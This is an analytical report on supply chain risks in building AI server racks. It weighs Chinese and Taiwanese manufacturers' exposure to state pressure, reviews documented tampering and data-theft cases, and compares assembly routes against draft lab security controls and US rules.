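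It is also unclear how much of FII's revenue comes from China. The company receives most of its revenue in foreign currencies, mainly US dollars, which suggests that foreign customers matter more than Chinese ones. But its customers also include Alibaba and JD.com, and in December 2025 it announced a further 2 billion yuan for its cloud computing subsidiary in Tianjin. FII's exposure to China could therefore keep growing even as most of its AI racks come from other countries.

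FII's staff figures imply a workforce of about 228,000 but don't show how many work in China. The number is probably large, since FII has subsidiaries in more than a dozen Chinese cities, and many of these subsidiaries make phone parts. FII also shares some of its knowledge between countries. Its half-year report describes a global system for assigning staff, which helps new foreign plants start quickly, and a shared digital system for managing production and supplies.

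Shared company systems are good for business but could make it easier for Chinese officials to collect information. If staff in Shenzhen can see a Houston plant's orders and test results, officials don't need anyone in Texas to obtain them. An engineer who spends six months at a plant in Mexico may have family in Zhengzhou, which could expose the engineer to official pressure. A buyer should ask which records staff in China can open and who there can approve firmware changes.

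Debt could also give Beijing leverage. FII had 102 billion yuan of short-term loans in June 2026, equal to a fifth of its assets. The more of this money state banks lent, the more they could hurt FII by refusing to renew the loans. Subsidies give Beijing little leverage by comparison. The government grants that FII listed separately totaled 206 million yuan in the first half of 2026, less than 1 percent of its profit before tax.

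### The inspections of October 2023

On 22 October 2023, the state-run Global Times reported that Chinese tax officials had inspected Foxconn companies in Guangdong and Jiangsu provinces, and that officials had also investigated Foxconn's land use in Henan and Hubei. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and described no specific offence. Foxconn said it would cooperate.

The timing made many people suspect a political motive. Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, was running for president of Taiwan as an independent. He had left the company's board in September but still owned about an eighth of it. Analysts expected him to split the opposition vote, which would help Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party, the candidate Beijing most wanted to lose. Gou had said in August that he would not give in if Beijing threatened Foxconn's assets.

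China's Taiwan Affairs Office called the inspections normal law enforcement, but added that Taiwanese companies profiting in China should also help relations between the two sides. That remark is strange for a routine tax inspection, and it is better evidence of a political message than the timing alone.

An earlier case makes a political motive more plausible. In November 2021 Xinhua reported that the Chinese businesses of Far Eastern Group, a Taiwanese conglomerate, faced 474 million yuan (about $74 million) in fines and back taxes for alleged violations of tax and land-use rules, among others. The Taiwan Affairs Office linked the case to support for Taiwanese independence, and the group's chairman, Douglas Hsu, soon published a letter opposing independence.

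But Foxconn may also have had real problems with land. In 2018 Hon Hai promised to compensate FII for penalties over sites that Hon Hai's companies had failed to develop on schedule, or for which they lacked ownership documents. Companies often make such promises before a listing. This one shows that Foxconn's lawyers had considered the risk, but not what the inspectors were looking for five years later.

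In the only known penalty, tax officials in Wuhan reportedly fined one Foxconn company 20,000 yuan, about $2,800, over its research deductions. Either the inspectors found little, or the publicity had already served its purpose. Gou withdrew from the election on 24 November, but he was doing badly in the polls, so the inspections may not have been the reason.

Officials most likely used ordinary powers partly to send a political message. There is no public evidence that they asked Foxconn to alter a product or hand over customers' data. Beijing is therefore probably willing to pressure Foxconn through its factories, but the case doesn't show that it has used this pressure to interfere with servers.

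### Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn

The other three large Taiwanese manufacturers have fewer ties to China. None has a subsidiary like FII, which owns foreign server plants and is listed on a Chinese stock exchange, so Beijing would have to pressure them through their Chinese factories, staff and suppliers.

| Company | Chinese company in the ownership chain | Property in China | Revenue that depends on China | Staff in China |
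|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | FII, for much of the server business | Many plants; FII's mainland assets are worth $19 billion | Probably substantial, including phones | Very many |
| Quanta | None known | Laptop plants in Shanghai, Changshu and Chongqing | Probably 16 percent or less | Many |
| Wistron | None known | Plants in Chongqing, Chengdu and Zhongshan | Unclear; mainly laptops and other electronics | Many |
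| Wiwynn | None known | No factory on its supply chain chart | Probably little | Probably few |

The estimate for Quanta is the share of its revenue that comes from products other than servers, based on Visible Alpha's figures, and it assumes that Quanta makes nearly all its servers outside China. Losing its Chinese plants would still be expensive, but Quanta could survive the loss more easily than ten years ago.

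Wiwynn looks safest, though it is still tied to Wistron, its parent and one of its suppliers. If Beijing threatened Wistron's plants in Chongqing, Wistron's managers could pass the pressure on to Wiwynn. They would have less reason to do so if those plants earned much less than Wiwynn.

A buyer can replace some of these rough entries with exact figures from the accounts of Taiwanese listed companies, which must include a note on their investments in mainland China. The note gives the amount invested, the book value and the profits. It lists subsidiaries individually, so a buyer can tell a large laptop factory from a small service office. It doesn't cover employees' family ties, such as how many engineers at a plant in Texas have relatives near that factory.

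### Lenovo and Inspur

Lenovo has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina and is listed in Hong Kong. Its largest shareholder, with about 30 percent, is Legend Holdings, a Chinese investment company. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, owns about 29 percent of Legend through a holding company. This gives the Chinese state an indirect stake of only about 9 percent in Lenovo, which understates its influence because Lenovo's top managers, research staff and home market are all partly in China.

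Lenovo builds servers outside China in Monterrey, Mexico, and Üllő, Hungary. In 2024 it announced plans to make 50,000 AI servers a year in Puducherry, India. It is unclear which plant builds its GB300 racks. Alat, a Saudi state-owned company, has invested $2 billion in Lenovo through convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. A buyer who checked only Lenovo's current shareholders would miss this Saudi state investment. Alat and Lenovo also planned a factory in Riyadh.

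The United States has treated Inspur, another large Chinese server maker, much more harshly. The government of Shandong province controls Inspur's parent group. In March 2023 the US Commerce Department put that group on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send it American technology. The department said Inspur had acquired American products to support China's military modernisation.

In March 2025, the US Commerce Department added six Inspur subsidiaries to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The six included the group's main server maker, Inspur Electronic Information, and a subsidiary in Taiwan. The department said they had helped develop supercomputers for military use. It did not add Aivres, an Inspur affiliate in California that sells servers with Nvidia chips.

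In September 2025 the department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list, but in November it suspended that rule for a year. A buyer should check whether the rule applies again. Even if it does, a 50 percent threshold can miss shareholders who control a company with a smaller stake. Legend, for example, is Lenovo's most important shareholder but owns far less than half the shares.

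The Entity List limits what Inspur can obtain, mainly to stop American technology from helping the Chinese military. It doesn't forbid an American lab from buying an Inspur server, and a company's absence from the list doesn't mean that its plants are safe.

### Two plants in Monterrey

Quanta and Lenovo both build servers in Monterrey. Kelly notes that the industrial property Chinese companies have recently taken up in Mexico is heavily concentrated there, although this partly reflects the city's large car industry. The two plants operate under the same Mexican laws, hire from the same labour market and ship across the same border. A foreign intelligence service could try to bribe a technician at either one.

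Lenovo and Quanta differ in how an instruction from Beijing would reach them. Lenovo's managers in China could send staff in Monterrey a new firmware version or ask them for a list of customers, and the staff would probably treat it as normal work. Chinese officials would need the cooperation of only a few people, all within reach of Chinese police. At Quanta, the managers with that authority are in Taiwan, so Beijing would have to threaten the company's Chinese plants, find someone willing to act secretly, or persuade a Taiwanese company to betray its largest customers.

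The Lenovo plant is therefore more exposed to tampering and collection by China. It is also more exposed to denial by the United States, because Washington could restrict Lenovo, as it did Inspur, and cut off its supply of Nvidia chips. Quanta is more exposed to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, but a blockade might also disrupt Lenovo, whose Nvidia racks probably need Taiwanese boards.

That shared supply also narrows the difference in tampering risk. If both plants receive finished trays from the same factory in Taiwan, neither owner controls the stage with the deepest access to the hardware. Ownership matters most for the work the Monterrey plant does itself, such as loading firmware and integrating racks, and for the customer records it keeps.

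### Commercial reasons to resist

Manufacturers have a strong reason to refuse such requests, because a company caught altering an American customer's servers could lose that customer and probably most of the others. Hon Hai's directors know that its shareholders would lose far more from a scandal than they could gain by pleasing Beijing.

Closing Foxconn's factories would hurt China too. FII is Shenzhen's largest manufacturer by revenue, and Foxconn employs huge numbers of people in poorer provinces such as Henan. Closures would put Chinese citizens out of work and encourage other foreign companies to leave. This probably helps explain why the 2023 inspections ended so mildly.

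But shareholders can also punish a company for angering Beijing. FII's shares fell 10 percent, the most Shanghai's rules allowed in one day, on the first trading day after the Global Times report. FII's mainland assets are worth more than two and a half years of profit at its current rate. Managers who face both a threat and a possible scandal may decide that quiet cooperation is the least bad choice, especially if they expect nobody to find out.

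The commercial argument is therefore stronger for tampering, which leaves evidence in a customer's data centre for years, than for collection, since the customer may never learn that anyone shared its order book.

A company's profits don't protect an engineer whom the police have detained, and officials may approach the engineer without telling the company. Douglas Hsu's letter shows that even the chairman of a large business group may give Beijing something it wants after a costly investigation. Making a political statement is much easier than supplying a modified circuit board, so his case is only weak evidence of what a server maker would do.

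## Known and alleged cases of interference with hardware in manufacture

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state altered an AI server while a factory was building it. But states have altered other kinds of equipment before delivery, and criminals have repeatedly stolen files from companies that build AI servers.

The table grades the main cases. "Proved" means that an official body, the company attacked or a guilty plea has confirmed the main facts. "Credibly reported" means that the story is based on documents nobody has seriously challenged. "Disputed" means that the people best placed to know deny the story.

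| Case | Kind of interference | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG cipher machines, from 1970 | Tampering by the maker's secret owners | Proved |
| US interception of network equipment, reported in 2014 | Tampering in transit | Credibly reported |
| Chips on Supermicro boards, reported in 2018 | Tampering in a factory | Disputed |
| Other Supermicro incidents, reported in 2021 | Tampering, partly through firmware | Disputed |
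| Exploding pagers in Lebanon, 2024 | Tampering by a disguised maker | Proved |
| Break-ins at Foxconn, Quanta and GIGABYTE, 2020–2026 | Collection, with some denial | Attacks proved; the size of the thefts rests mainly on the gangs' claims |
| Supermicro servers diverted to China, 2024–2025 | None of the three; evasion of export controls | Proved for one defendant; two others not convicted |

### The chips on Supermicro's boards

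Bloomberg Businessweek published the best-known allegation on 4 October 2018. According to the South China Morning Post's *Amazon and Supermicro back Tim Cook and call for Bloomberg to withdraw*, it cited 17 unnamed people from intelligence agencies and businesses, who claimed that Chinese spies had placed chips inside equipment used by about 30 companies and several US government agencies. Factories in China had supposedly added the chips, said to be the size of a grain of rice, to Supermicro's motherboards. Fortune (2018) reported that, in Bloomberg's account, both Apple and security experts working for Amazon had found the chips in 2015. If true, this would be a case of tampering at board assembly, the stage that gives the deepest access to the hardware.

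Apple and Amazon denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was under no gag order. It also said that Topsy, a search company it had bought, had used about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not 7,000. Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg's sources had confused the story with a 2016 incident, when it found an infected driver (a small program that runs a piece of hardware) on a single Supermicro server. Apple had judged that infection to be an accident.

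Bloomberg had linked the discovery to Amazon's purchase of Elemental, a video company that used Supermicro boards. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, replied in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, that the report identified no modified chips, and that Bloomberg had never seen it.

Both companies had a commercial reason to deny the story, but they could have done so vaguely or declined to comment. A listed company that publishes specific false statements risks lawsuits from its shareholders, and many employees could have exposed a lie. A senior engineer involved in Apple's internal investigation told BuzzFeed News, "We were given nothing. No hardware. No chips. No emails," as Gizmodo reported. The denials are therefore strong evidence about Apple and Amazon, but much weaker evidence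 about the other companies, most of which Bloomberg didn't name.

American officials mostly supported the companies. The Department of Homeland Security had "no reason to doubt" their statements, according to Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms’ China hack denials* (2018). Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told a Senate committee a few days later that her department had no evidence for the story. FBI Director Christopher Wray warned senators to "be careful what you read" but, as is usual for the bureau, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nielsen still called supply chain attacks "a very real and emerging threat", according to CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’*.

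Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA) searched the intelligence he had access to and found no support for the allegation. "We're befuddled," he said, according to AppleInsider. He also asked anyone who knew more to come forward. Joyce could have protected an investigation more easily by refusing to discuss it, as Wray did, than by misleading the public.

Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine its boards. The firm, which a source identified to Reuters as Nardello, found no malicious hardware in current or older models (Menn, 2018, *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*). Supermicro (2018) said the firm tested a "representative sample" that included the type of board pictured in Bloomberg's article. The review, which Supermicro paid for, is reasonable evidence against an implant in most boards of that type, but weak evidence against an attack on a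 few selected customers, because a sample can easily miss a handful of altered boards.

The strongest reason to doubt Bloomberg's story is that, eight years later, nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, an altered board, an internal report describing the discovery or a recording of the suspicious network traffic. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that if spies had put chips on motherboards in large numbers, someone would already have published a photograph. He considered the attack plausible but doubted that it had happened, partly because spies have easier and less obvious ways to add back doors to network equipment.

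### Bloomberg's 2021 follow-up

In February 2021 Bloomberg published a second story, which described the 2018 report as covering only part of a longer series of events. It alleged that Chinese operatives had targeted Supermicro's products for more than a decade, while American intelligence officials kept quiet so that they could study the attacks. Vumetric (2021) lists the incidents it cited:

- In 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its computers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start a server.
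- In 2014 Intel found that a Chinese hacking group had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies, according to Bloomberg's sources, that Chinese operatives had hidden an extra chip in one manufacturer's servers.

Only the 2015 warning closely resembles the original allegation. The Intel case involved a download after delivery, so it wouldn't show interference at a factory. The Intel case is the only one that Supermicro partly acknowledged. Supermicro (2021) said that an Intel employee had once raised a question, which the company could not verify but took steps to address. It said it had since replaced the update site with a more secure one. It also said that the US government had never contacted it about the alleged investigations and that several of the agencies involved still used its products.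 The NSA told Bloomberg it could not confirm that the incident it was asked about had occurred.

*Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) criticised the follow-up story's reliance on anonymous and second-hand sources. Bloomberg didn't try to strengthen its claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned the companies only to note that they had asked for retractions. It hadn't retracted the 2018 story. Hackett thought some espionage might have occurred, but couldn't tell what kind or how serious it was.

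The claim that Apple and Amazon found malicious chips is probably false. A narrower claim, that someone altered a few Supermicro boards for particular targets, remains possible but unproved. Neither is a known case of factory tampering, or a reason for a buyer to prefer another brand to Supermicro.

### Interception in transit and a secretly owned factory

There is better evidence that the United States has altered equipment before delivery. Edward Snowden leaked an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. It described how American officers diverted shipments of servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, added surveillance implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph showed staff opening a box with the logo of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. The newsletter also reported that one implant made contact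 with the agency only after several months.

The US government has never officially confirmed the programme, so it counts as credibly reported rather than proved. But the document came from the agency's own files, and Cisco took it seriously enough for its chief executive to complain to President Obama. In 2015 a Cisco executive said the company had shipped some equipment to unrelated addresses to make it harder for an interceptor to identify the real customer.

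A state that intercepts shipments can target a specific buyer without controlling a factory, because the shipping label shows the buyer's name and address. A complete AI rack is harder to intercept than a router because it is far heavier and the buyer is likely to notice a late delivery. Replacement boards, drives and network cards travel in small boxes and would be easier to divert.

A government can also own the manufacturer. In 1970 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. They had the company weaken the encryption in many of its machines so that both services could read customers' messages. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed the arrangement in 2020, using an internal CIA history, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry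 confirmed the main points later that year.

Crypto AG is the clearest case of a state using ownership to tamper with a product for decades. Most of its staff didn't know who the owners were. The parallel with AI servers is limited, because Foxconn and its rivals are listed companies and mostly build to designs that Nvidia or a hyperscaler can check. Crypto AG controlled its own designs, and its customers had to trust that the mathematics was sound.

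### The pagers and the licensed brand

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at almost the same time. Two-way radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the pager operation.

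The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo said it had licensed its name to BAC Consulting, a company in Budapest, and that BAC had designed and made the model. Hungary's government replied that BAC was only a trading intermediary with no factory in the country. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was a front for Israel. Taiwanese prosecutors later concluded that the pagers had been made outside Taiwan and cleared Gold Apollo. A customer could therefore not have used the brand or the licensee's address to find out where the pagers came from.

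Israel appears to have controlled the goods from the start and sold them through a company that looked ordinary, whereas the interference alleged in the Supermicro story would have required corrupting an honest production line. Using a false manufacturer is much easier with a cheap pager than with an AI rack, because each board in the rack needs thousands of dollars' worth of genuine Nvidia chips, and Nvidia decides who gets them. Hezbollah also had to buy through intermediaries because of sanctions, while a frontier lab can deal with a known manufacturer.

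The method is more plausible for the cheaper parts of a rack, such as fans, power supplies and cables, which can be sold under a familiar brand name under licence and pass through several distributors. The brand owner may not know who made a part, so a buyer who wants to find out has to trace it back to the plant.

### Break-ins at contract manufacturers

Theft from server makers is much better documented than tampering with servers. Ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand payment to release them, committed most of the known thefts. They usually also copy the files and threaten to publish them.

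| Date | Company | What the attackers took or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Foxconn, Ciudad Juárez | About 100 gigabytes of files; a demand for roughly $34 million |
| April 2021 | Quanta | Design drawings of Apple laptops; a demand for $50 million |
| August 2021 | GIGABYTE | 112 gigabytes, including confidential documents from chip and firmware suppliers |
| May 2022 | Foxconn, Tijuana | Unspecified data, which the gang threatened to publish |
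| May 2026 | Foxconn, North America | 8 terabytes, more than 11 million files |

The companies confirmed all five attacks but not everything the gangs claimed. In the 2020 case, the news site BleepingComputer reported that the DoppelPaymer gang said it had also locked about 1,200 servers and deleted backups. Foxconn said the attack hit a US information system that supported its operations in the Americas. A plant's records can therefore be exposed in another country, even if the building is well guarded. The files the gang first published were ordinary business documents, not designs.

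REvil, the gang that stole from Quanta, had more valuable material. They published some of Apple's drawings on the day of an Apple product launch and then tried to get Apple to pay instead of Quanta. Quanta said the attack had affected a small number of its servers.

The 2026 cyberattack on Foxconn is the case most relevant to AI hardware. CyberScoop reported that the attack disrupted some of Foxconn's North American factories, and a gang called Nitrogen claimed responsibility. AppleInsider identified one of the sites as Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The stolen files reportedly include hardware schematics, component information and internal instructions for projects involving Nvidia, AMD, Google and Dell, according to *Foxconn Confirms Cyberattack*. Foxconn told SecurityWeek that the affected factories were resuming normal production. It is less clear what the gang has, because extortionists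 gain by exaggerating and the samples Nitrogen published can't establish the contents of 11 million files.

AppleInsider mentions similar attacks on two other manufacturers, one in December 2025 on a Chinese company that assembles Apple products and one in January 2026 on Luxshare, another Apple supplier. ThaiCERT's *Tata Electronics Confirms Cyberattack After World Leaks Claims Theft* reports that Tata Electronics, which makes iPhones in India, confirmed an attack after a gang called World Leaks published the company's data. World Leaks concentrates on stealing data rather than locking it, and has also been linked to a breach that Dell confirmed in July 2025.

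Stolen files can also help someone attack servers later. The GIGABYTE files included source code from AMI, whose management controller firmware many server makers use. The security company Eclypsium studied the leaked code and in 2023 announced serious flaws that could let an attacker take control of servers remotely. Eclypsium reported the flaws so that AMI could fix them, but an intelligence service with the same files could have kept the flaws secret and exploited them.

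These cases suggest that collecting information is easier than tampering with hardware, because gangs with no known state support and no access to a production line obtained designs from some of the industry's largest manufacturers. The number of known cases is weaker evidence, since extortion gangs announce their thefts, whereas a state that altered a board would try to keep it secret for years. On RAND's scale, crime syndicates are two classes below the most capable states, so it is reasonable to assume that at least one of those states has secretly taken similar files.

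### The dummy servers

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send its AI servers to China without export licences. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The case is relevant here because the defendants allegedly used fake machines to deceive inspectors, though nobody is accused of altering a working server.

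The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and pretended to be their final user. Many were assembled in the United States, shipped to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and delivered to the Southeast Asian company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At IDC's average price for a GPU server in 2026, that would be nearly 15,000 machines, though these models may have cost more.

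Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to a summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the customer had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

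According to the Justice Department, the defendants filled the customer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers for an audit in August 2025. The real servers were already in China. The defendants used some of the replicas again that December for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before the inspectors arrived, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers so that they could move them to the replicas and their boxes.

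The Justice Department's account doesn't establish that the dummies passed either inspection. But the defendants would have been unlikely to reuse dummies that the August auditors had recognised, so the trick probably worked at least once. An auditor who only counts boxes and compares stickers with a list doesn't check the machines themselves. Switching the servers on would have exposed the dummies, but a warehouse rarely has the power or cooling to run thousands of AI servers.

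An altered server would be harder to detect than a dummy because it would start, report the right parts and work normally. The case also shows how much an audit depends on the people who arrange it. If the allegations are true, a senior manager helped choose the auditor and a co-founder pressured the compliance staff. A government with influence over a manufacturer's managers could use the same methods to hide a compromised production line from a customer's auditors.

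Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The allegations against them have not been proved. Supermicro is not a defendant. It says that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme and that it is helping investigators.

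### What the lack of a confirmed implant shows

No implant has been confirmed in an AI server. This is evidence that implants are rare, but its strength depends on how likely the public would be to hear about one. Someone would have to examine the right machine, recognise the change and decide to announce it, and each step could easily fail. In response to the original Bloomberg story, Krebs on Security (2018) pointed out that supply chain threats are hard to detect and verify. A lab that found an implant might keep it secret to avoid alarming investors, or because an intelligence agency wanted to watch what the attacker did next.

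Schneier's point about the missing photograph is a much better argument against a mass implant than against a targeted attack. Suppose a buyer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some state has altered AI servers in a factory. If the attack involved tens of thousands of machines, the chance of public exposure by now might be 90 percent, so hearing nothing should reduce the buyer's estimate to about 2 percent. If it involved only a few racks for one lab, the chance of exposure might be 5 percent, and the estimate should fall only to about 19 percent. These inputs are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

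The proved and credibly reported cases also give little reason to think that customers would find an implant themselves. The public learned of the American interceptions from a leaker, of the full Crypto AG arrangement from a leaked history, and of the pagers when they exploded. Some customers had suspected Crypto AG, but many kept buying its machines. A frontier lab with modern inspection equipment might do better than these victims, but it would be looking for a much smaller change in a much more complicated machine.

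Even so, factory implants in AI servers are probably uncommon. A state can often get what it wants by stealing passwords, exploiting software flaws or recruiting an employee, and it risks less if it is caught. Altering a board takes rare skills and may ruin a manufacturer the state would like to keep using. States have also had little time to target Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which have shipped in large numbers only since 2025. Such an operation could take years to prepare.

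These reasons apply least to the labs that a state most wants to reach. Strong defences against network attacks make the factory a more attractive way in, and an intelligence service might save its best implant for such a lab. An ordinary company renting GPUs can reasonably treat factory tampering as a remote risk, but the public record is too thin to reassure a frontier lab that expects attacks from the most capable states, at least until more buyers take delivered boards apart and publish the results, including those that find nothing.

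## Choosing, contracting for and inspecting assembly

For an American lab worried about Chinese interference, moving board assembly out of Taiwan reduces the risk more than moving rack assembly from Mexico to Texas. Contracts and inspections can reduce the remaining risk, but neither is reliable against a state that alters only a few boards. US law leaves most of the choice to the buyer.

### Three routes for the same rack

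A lab ordering Nvidia racks with boards from Taiwan could have a Taiwanese-owned company such as Wiwynn build the servers and racks in Ciudad Juárez or Texas, or a Chinese-owned company such as Lenovo build them in Monterrey. The table scores each route from 1 (least exposed) to 5 (most exposed). The scores are rough judgements of how easily a state could interfere, not of how much damage it would do.

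| Stage | Interference | Taiwanese-owned, Juárez | Taiwanese-owned, Texas | Chinese-owned, Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board assembly in Taiwan | Tampering | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Board assembly in Taiwan | Collection | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Board assembly in Taiwan | Denial | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Server assembly | Tampering | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Server assembly | Collection | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Server assembly | Denial | 3 | 1 | 4 |
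| Rack integration | Tampering | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Rack integration | Collection | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Rack integration | Denial | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Board assembly has the same scores on every route because the boards come from the same place. The tampering score weighs the difficulty of altering a board against China's record of recruiting people in Taiwan, and the denial score reflects the risk of a blockade.

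Texas scores better than Juárez mainly because an agent in Texas is more likely to go to prison, and because the finished racks don't have to cross a border. Texas still gets a 2 for tampering because plants there are also hiring fast. Collection scores are higher for rack integration than for server assembly because staff know who the buyer is by that stage.

The Chinese-owned plant scores worst because managers in China direct its work. Its denial score mainly reflects the US government's power to cut off its supply of Nvidia chips.

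The scores for Juárez and Texas assume an owner with few ties to China. A Houston plant owned by FII, Foxconn's Shanghai-listed subsidiary, should probably score 3 for tampering and 4 for collection, no better than Juárez on either.

A state needs only one weak stage to interfere, so the next table gives the highest of each route's scores rather than their sum. It also shows the effect of getting the boards from Wistron's plant in Fort Worth instead. Those boards would score 2 for tampering, 2 for collection and 3 for denial, because their chips still depend on Taiwan.

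| Route | Tampering | Collection | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese-owned, Juárez | 3, unchanged | 4, unchanged | 5, falls to 3 |
| Taiwanese-owned, Texas | 3, falls to 2 | 3, unchanged | 5, falls to 3 |
| Chinese-owned, Mexico | 4, unchanged | 5, unchanged | 5, falls to 4 |

If the boards are made in Taiwan, assembling the racks in Texas rather than Juárez improves only the collection score. Moving board production out of Taiwan improves the denial score on every route, but it improves the tampering score only for racks built in Texas, because a plant in Mexico remains a weak point. That one-point gain in tampering matters more than its size suggests, because reinstalling software can't repair an altered board.

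A buyer could lose these gains by overlooking where the trays are assembled. If boards from Fort Worth went to Taiwan for server assembly, that stage would receive Taiwan's scores, including the 5 for denial. The option also applies only to Nvidia racks, because nobody has announced an American plant for the boards in Google's or Amazon's racks.

### Supplier controls in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard as additions to a catalogue of security measures, called controls, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Several of these controls affect the choice of a plant.

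Labs should use a diverse set of suppliers for critical parts where they can, and compensate with other protections where the market is too small. Diversity mainly protects against denial of supply, but a lab that bought boards from both Foxconn and Wistron could still lose both suppliers in a blockade of Taiwan. A second supplier can also make tampering easier, because an attacker needs to corrupt only one of them to get an altered board into the lab.

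Another control requires a main contractor to pass its security terms down to its subcontractors. The draft extends the lab's checks to "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". For a lab that rents racks, the cloud provider is the third party, the rack builder the fourth and the board assembly plant the fifth. The factory that made the bare circuit board, which may be in China, is the sixth.

NIST groups its controls into baselines for systems that need low, moderate or high protection. CSF Tools' *SR-3*, an online copy of the catalogue, shows that neither of these two controls is in any baseline. A manufacturer could therefore meet the high baseline without having a second supplier or binding its subcontractors.

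Before accepting AI chips, a lab should test a sample to check that they keep their memory hidden from the rest of the server, produce valid attestation reports and reject unsigned firmware. These tests could miss an altered circuit board because they examine only the chip. The draft therefore has a separate control that calls for inspecting critical hardware with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before it enters use and periodically afterwards. The draft doesn't set a sample size for the chip tests or the physical inspections.

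Labs should also review all their suppliers continuously against the same criteria. NIST's text for this control covers foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) and the supplier's ability to assess its own suppliers. But the draft doesn't specify how much foreign influence is too much. The largest builders of AI racks are all Taiwanese, so each lab has to decide which foreign ties it will accept.

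None of the draft's supply chain controls specifies where assembly should take place, so a lab could follow the whole draft and still buy every board from one city. The closest is the inspection control, which lists a change of factory location as a reason to inspect. The supplier inventory has to record each supplier's identity, products and risk level, but not the address of the plant. An appendix lists unsettled questions, and the two under supply chain security are about screening data.

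Some security experts would rather reduce the need to trust the factory. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks areas for work with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. By importance, it ranks confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, fourth and a tamper-resistant module for model weights eighth. Hardware sourcing isn't in the top ten. Sourcing still matters, because someone has to build the protected hardware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modified a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other security mechanism.

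### Which American rules bind a private lab

Most US restrictions on Chinese hardware apply to government agencies and their contractors. A private lab without government contracts can buy a rack that a Chinese-owned company assembled in Mexico, unless the government restricts that company or blocks the deal.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Federal agencies and their contractors | Telecoms and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies | In force |
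| Section 5949 | Federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts | Chips from three Chinese manufacturers | Takes effect 23 December 2027 |
| Supply-chain exclusion orders | Federal agencies and their contractors | The products or companies in each order | In force; a buyer should check for new orders |
| Commerce's technology-transaction rules | Private companies | Technology from China and other foreign adversaries | Data centre measure shelved |
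| FCC equipment rules | Companies that import, market or sell devices | New devices with certain parts from listed companies | Adopted in July 2026 |

Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act stops agencies from buying the listed equipment. It also stops them from contracting with companies that use it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to government work. A lab that sells to the government therefore has to check the network equipment and cameras in its own data centres.

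Section 5949, from a later defence act, concerns chips made by SMIC, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies (Clifford, 2026, *SMIC, ChangXin Memory Chips Face Ban in Proposed US Agency Rule*). Mayer Brown (2026) describes the ban as applying to "critical systems", such as those the government uses for intelligence or military command. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) suggests a wider ban, under which agencies can't buy products that contain the chips and, for critical systems, also can't buy products that use those products.

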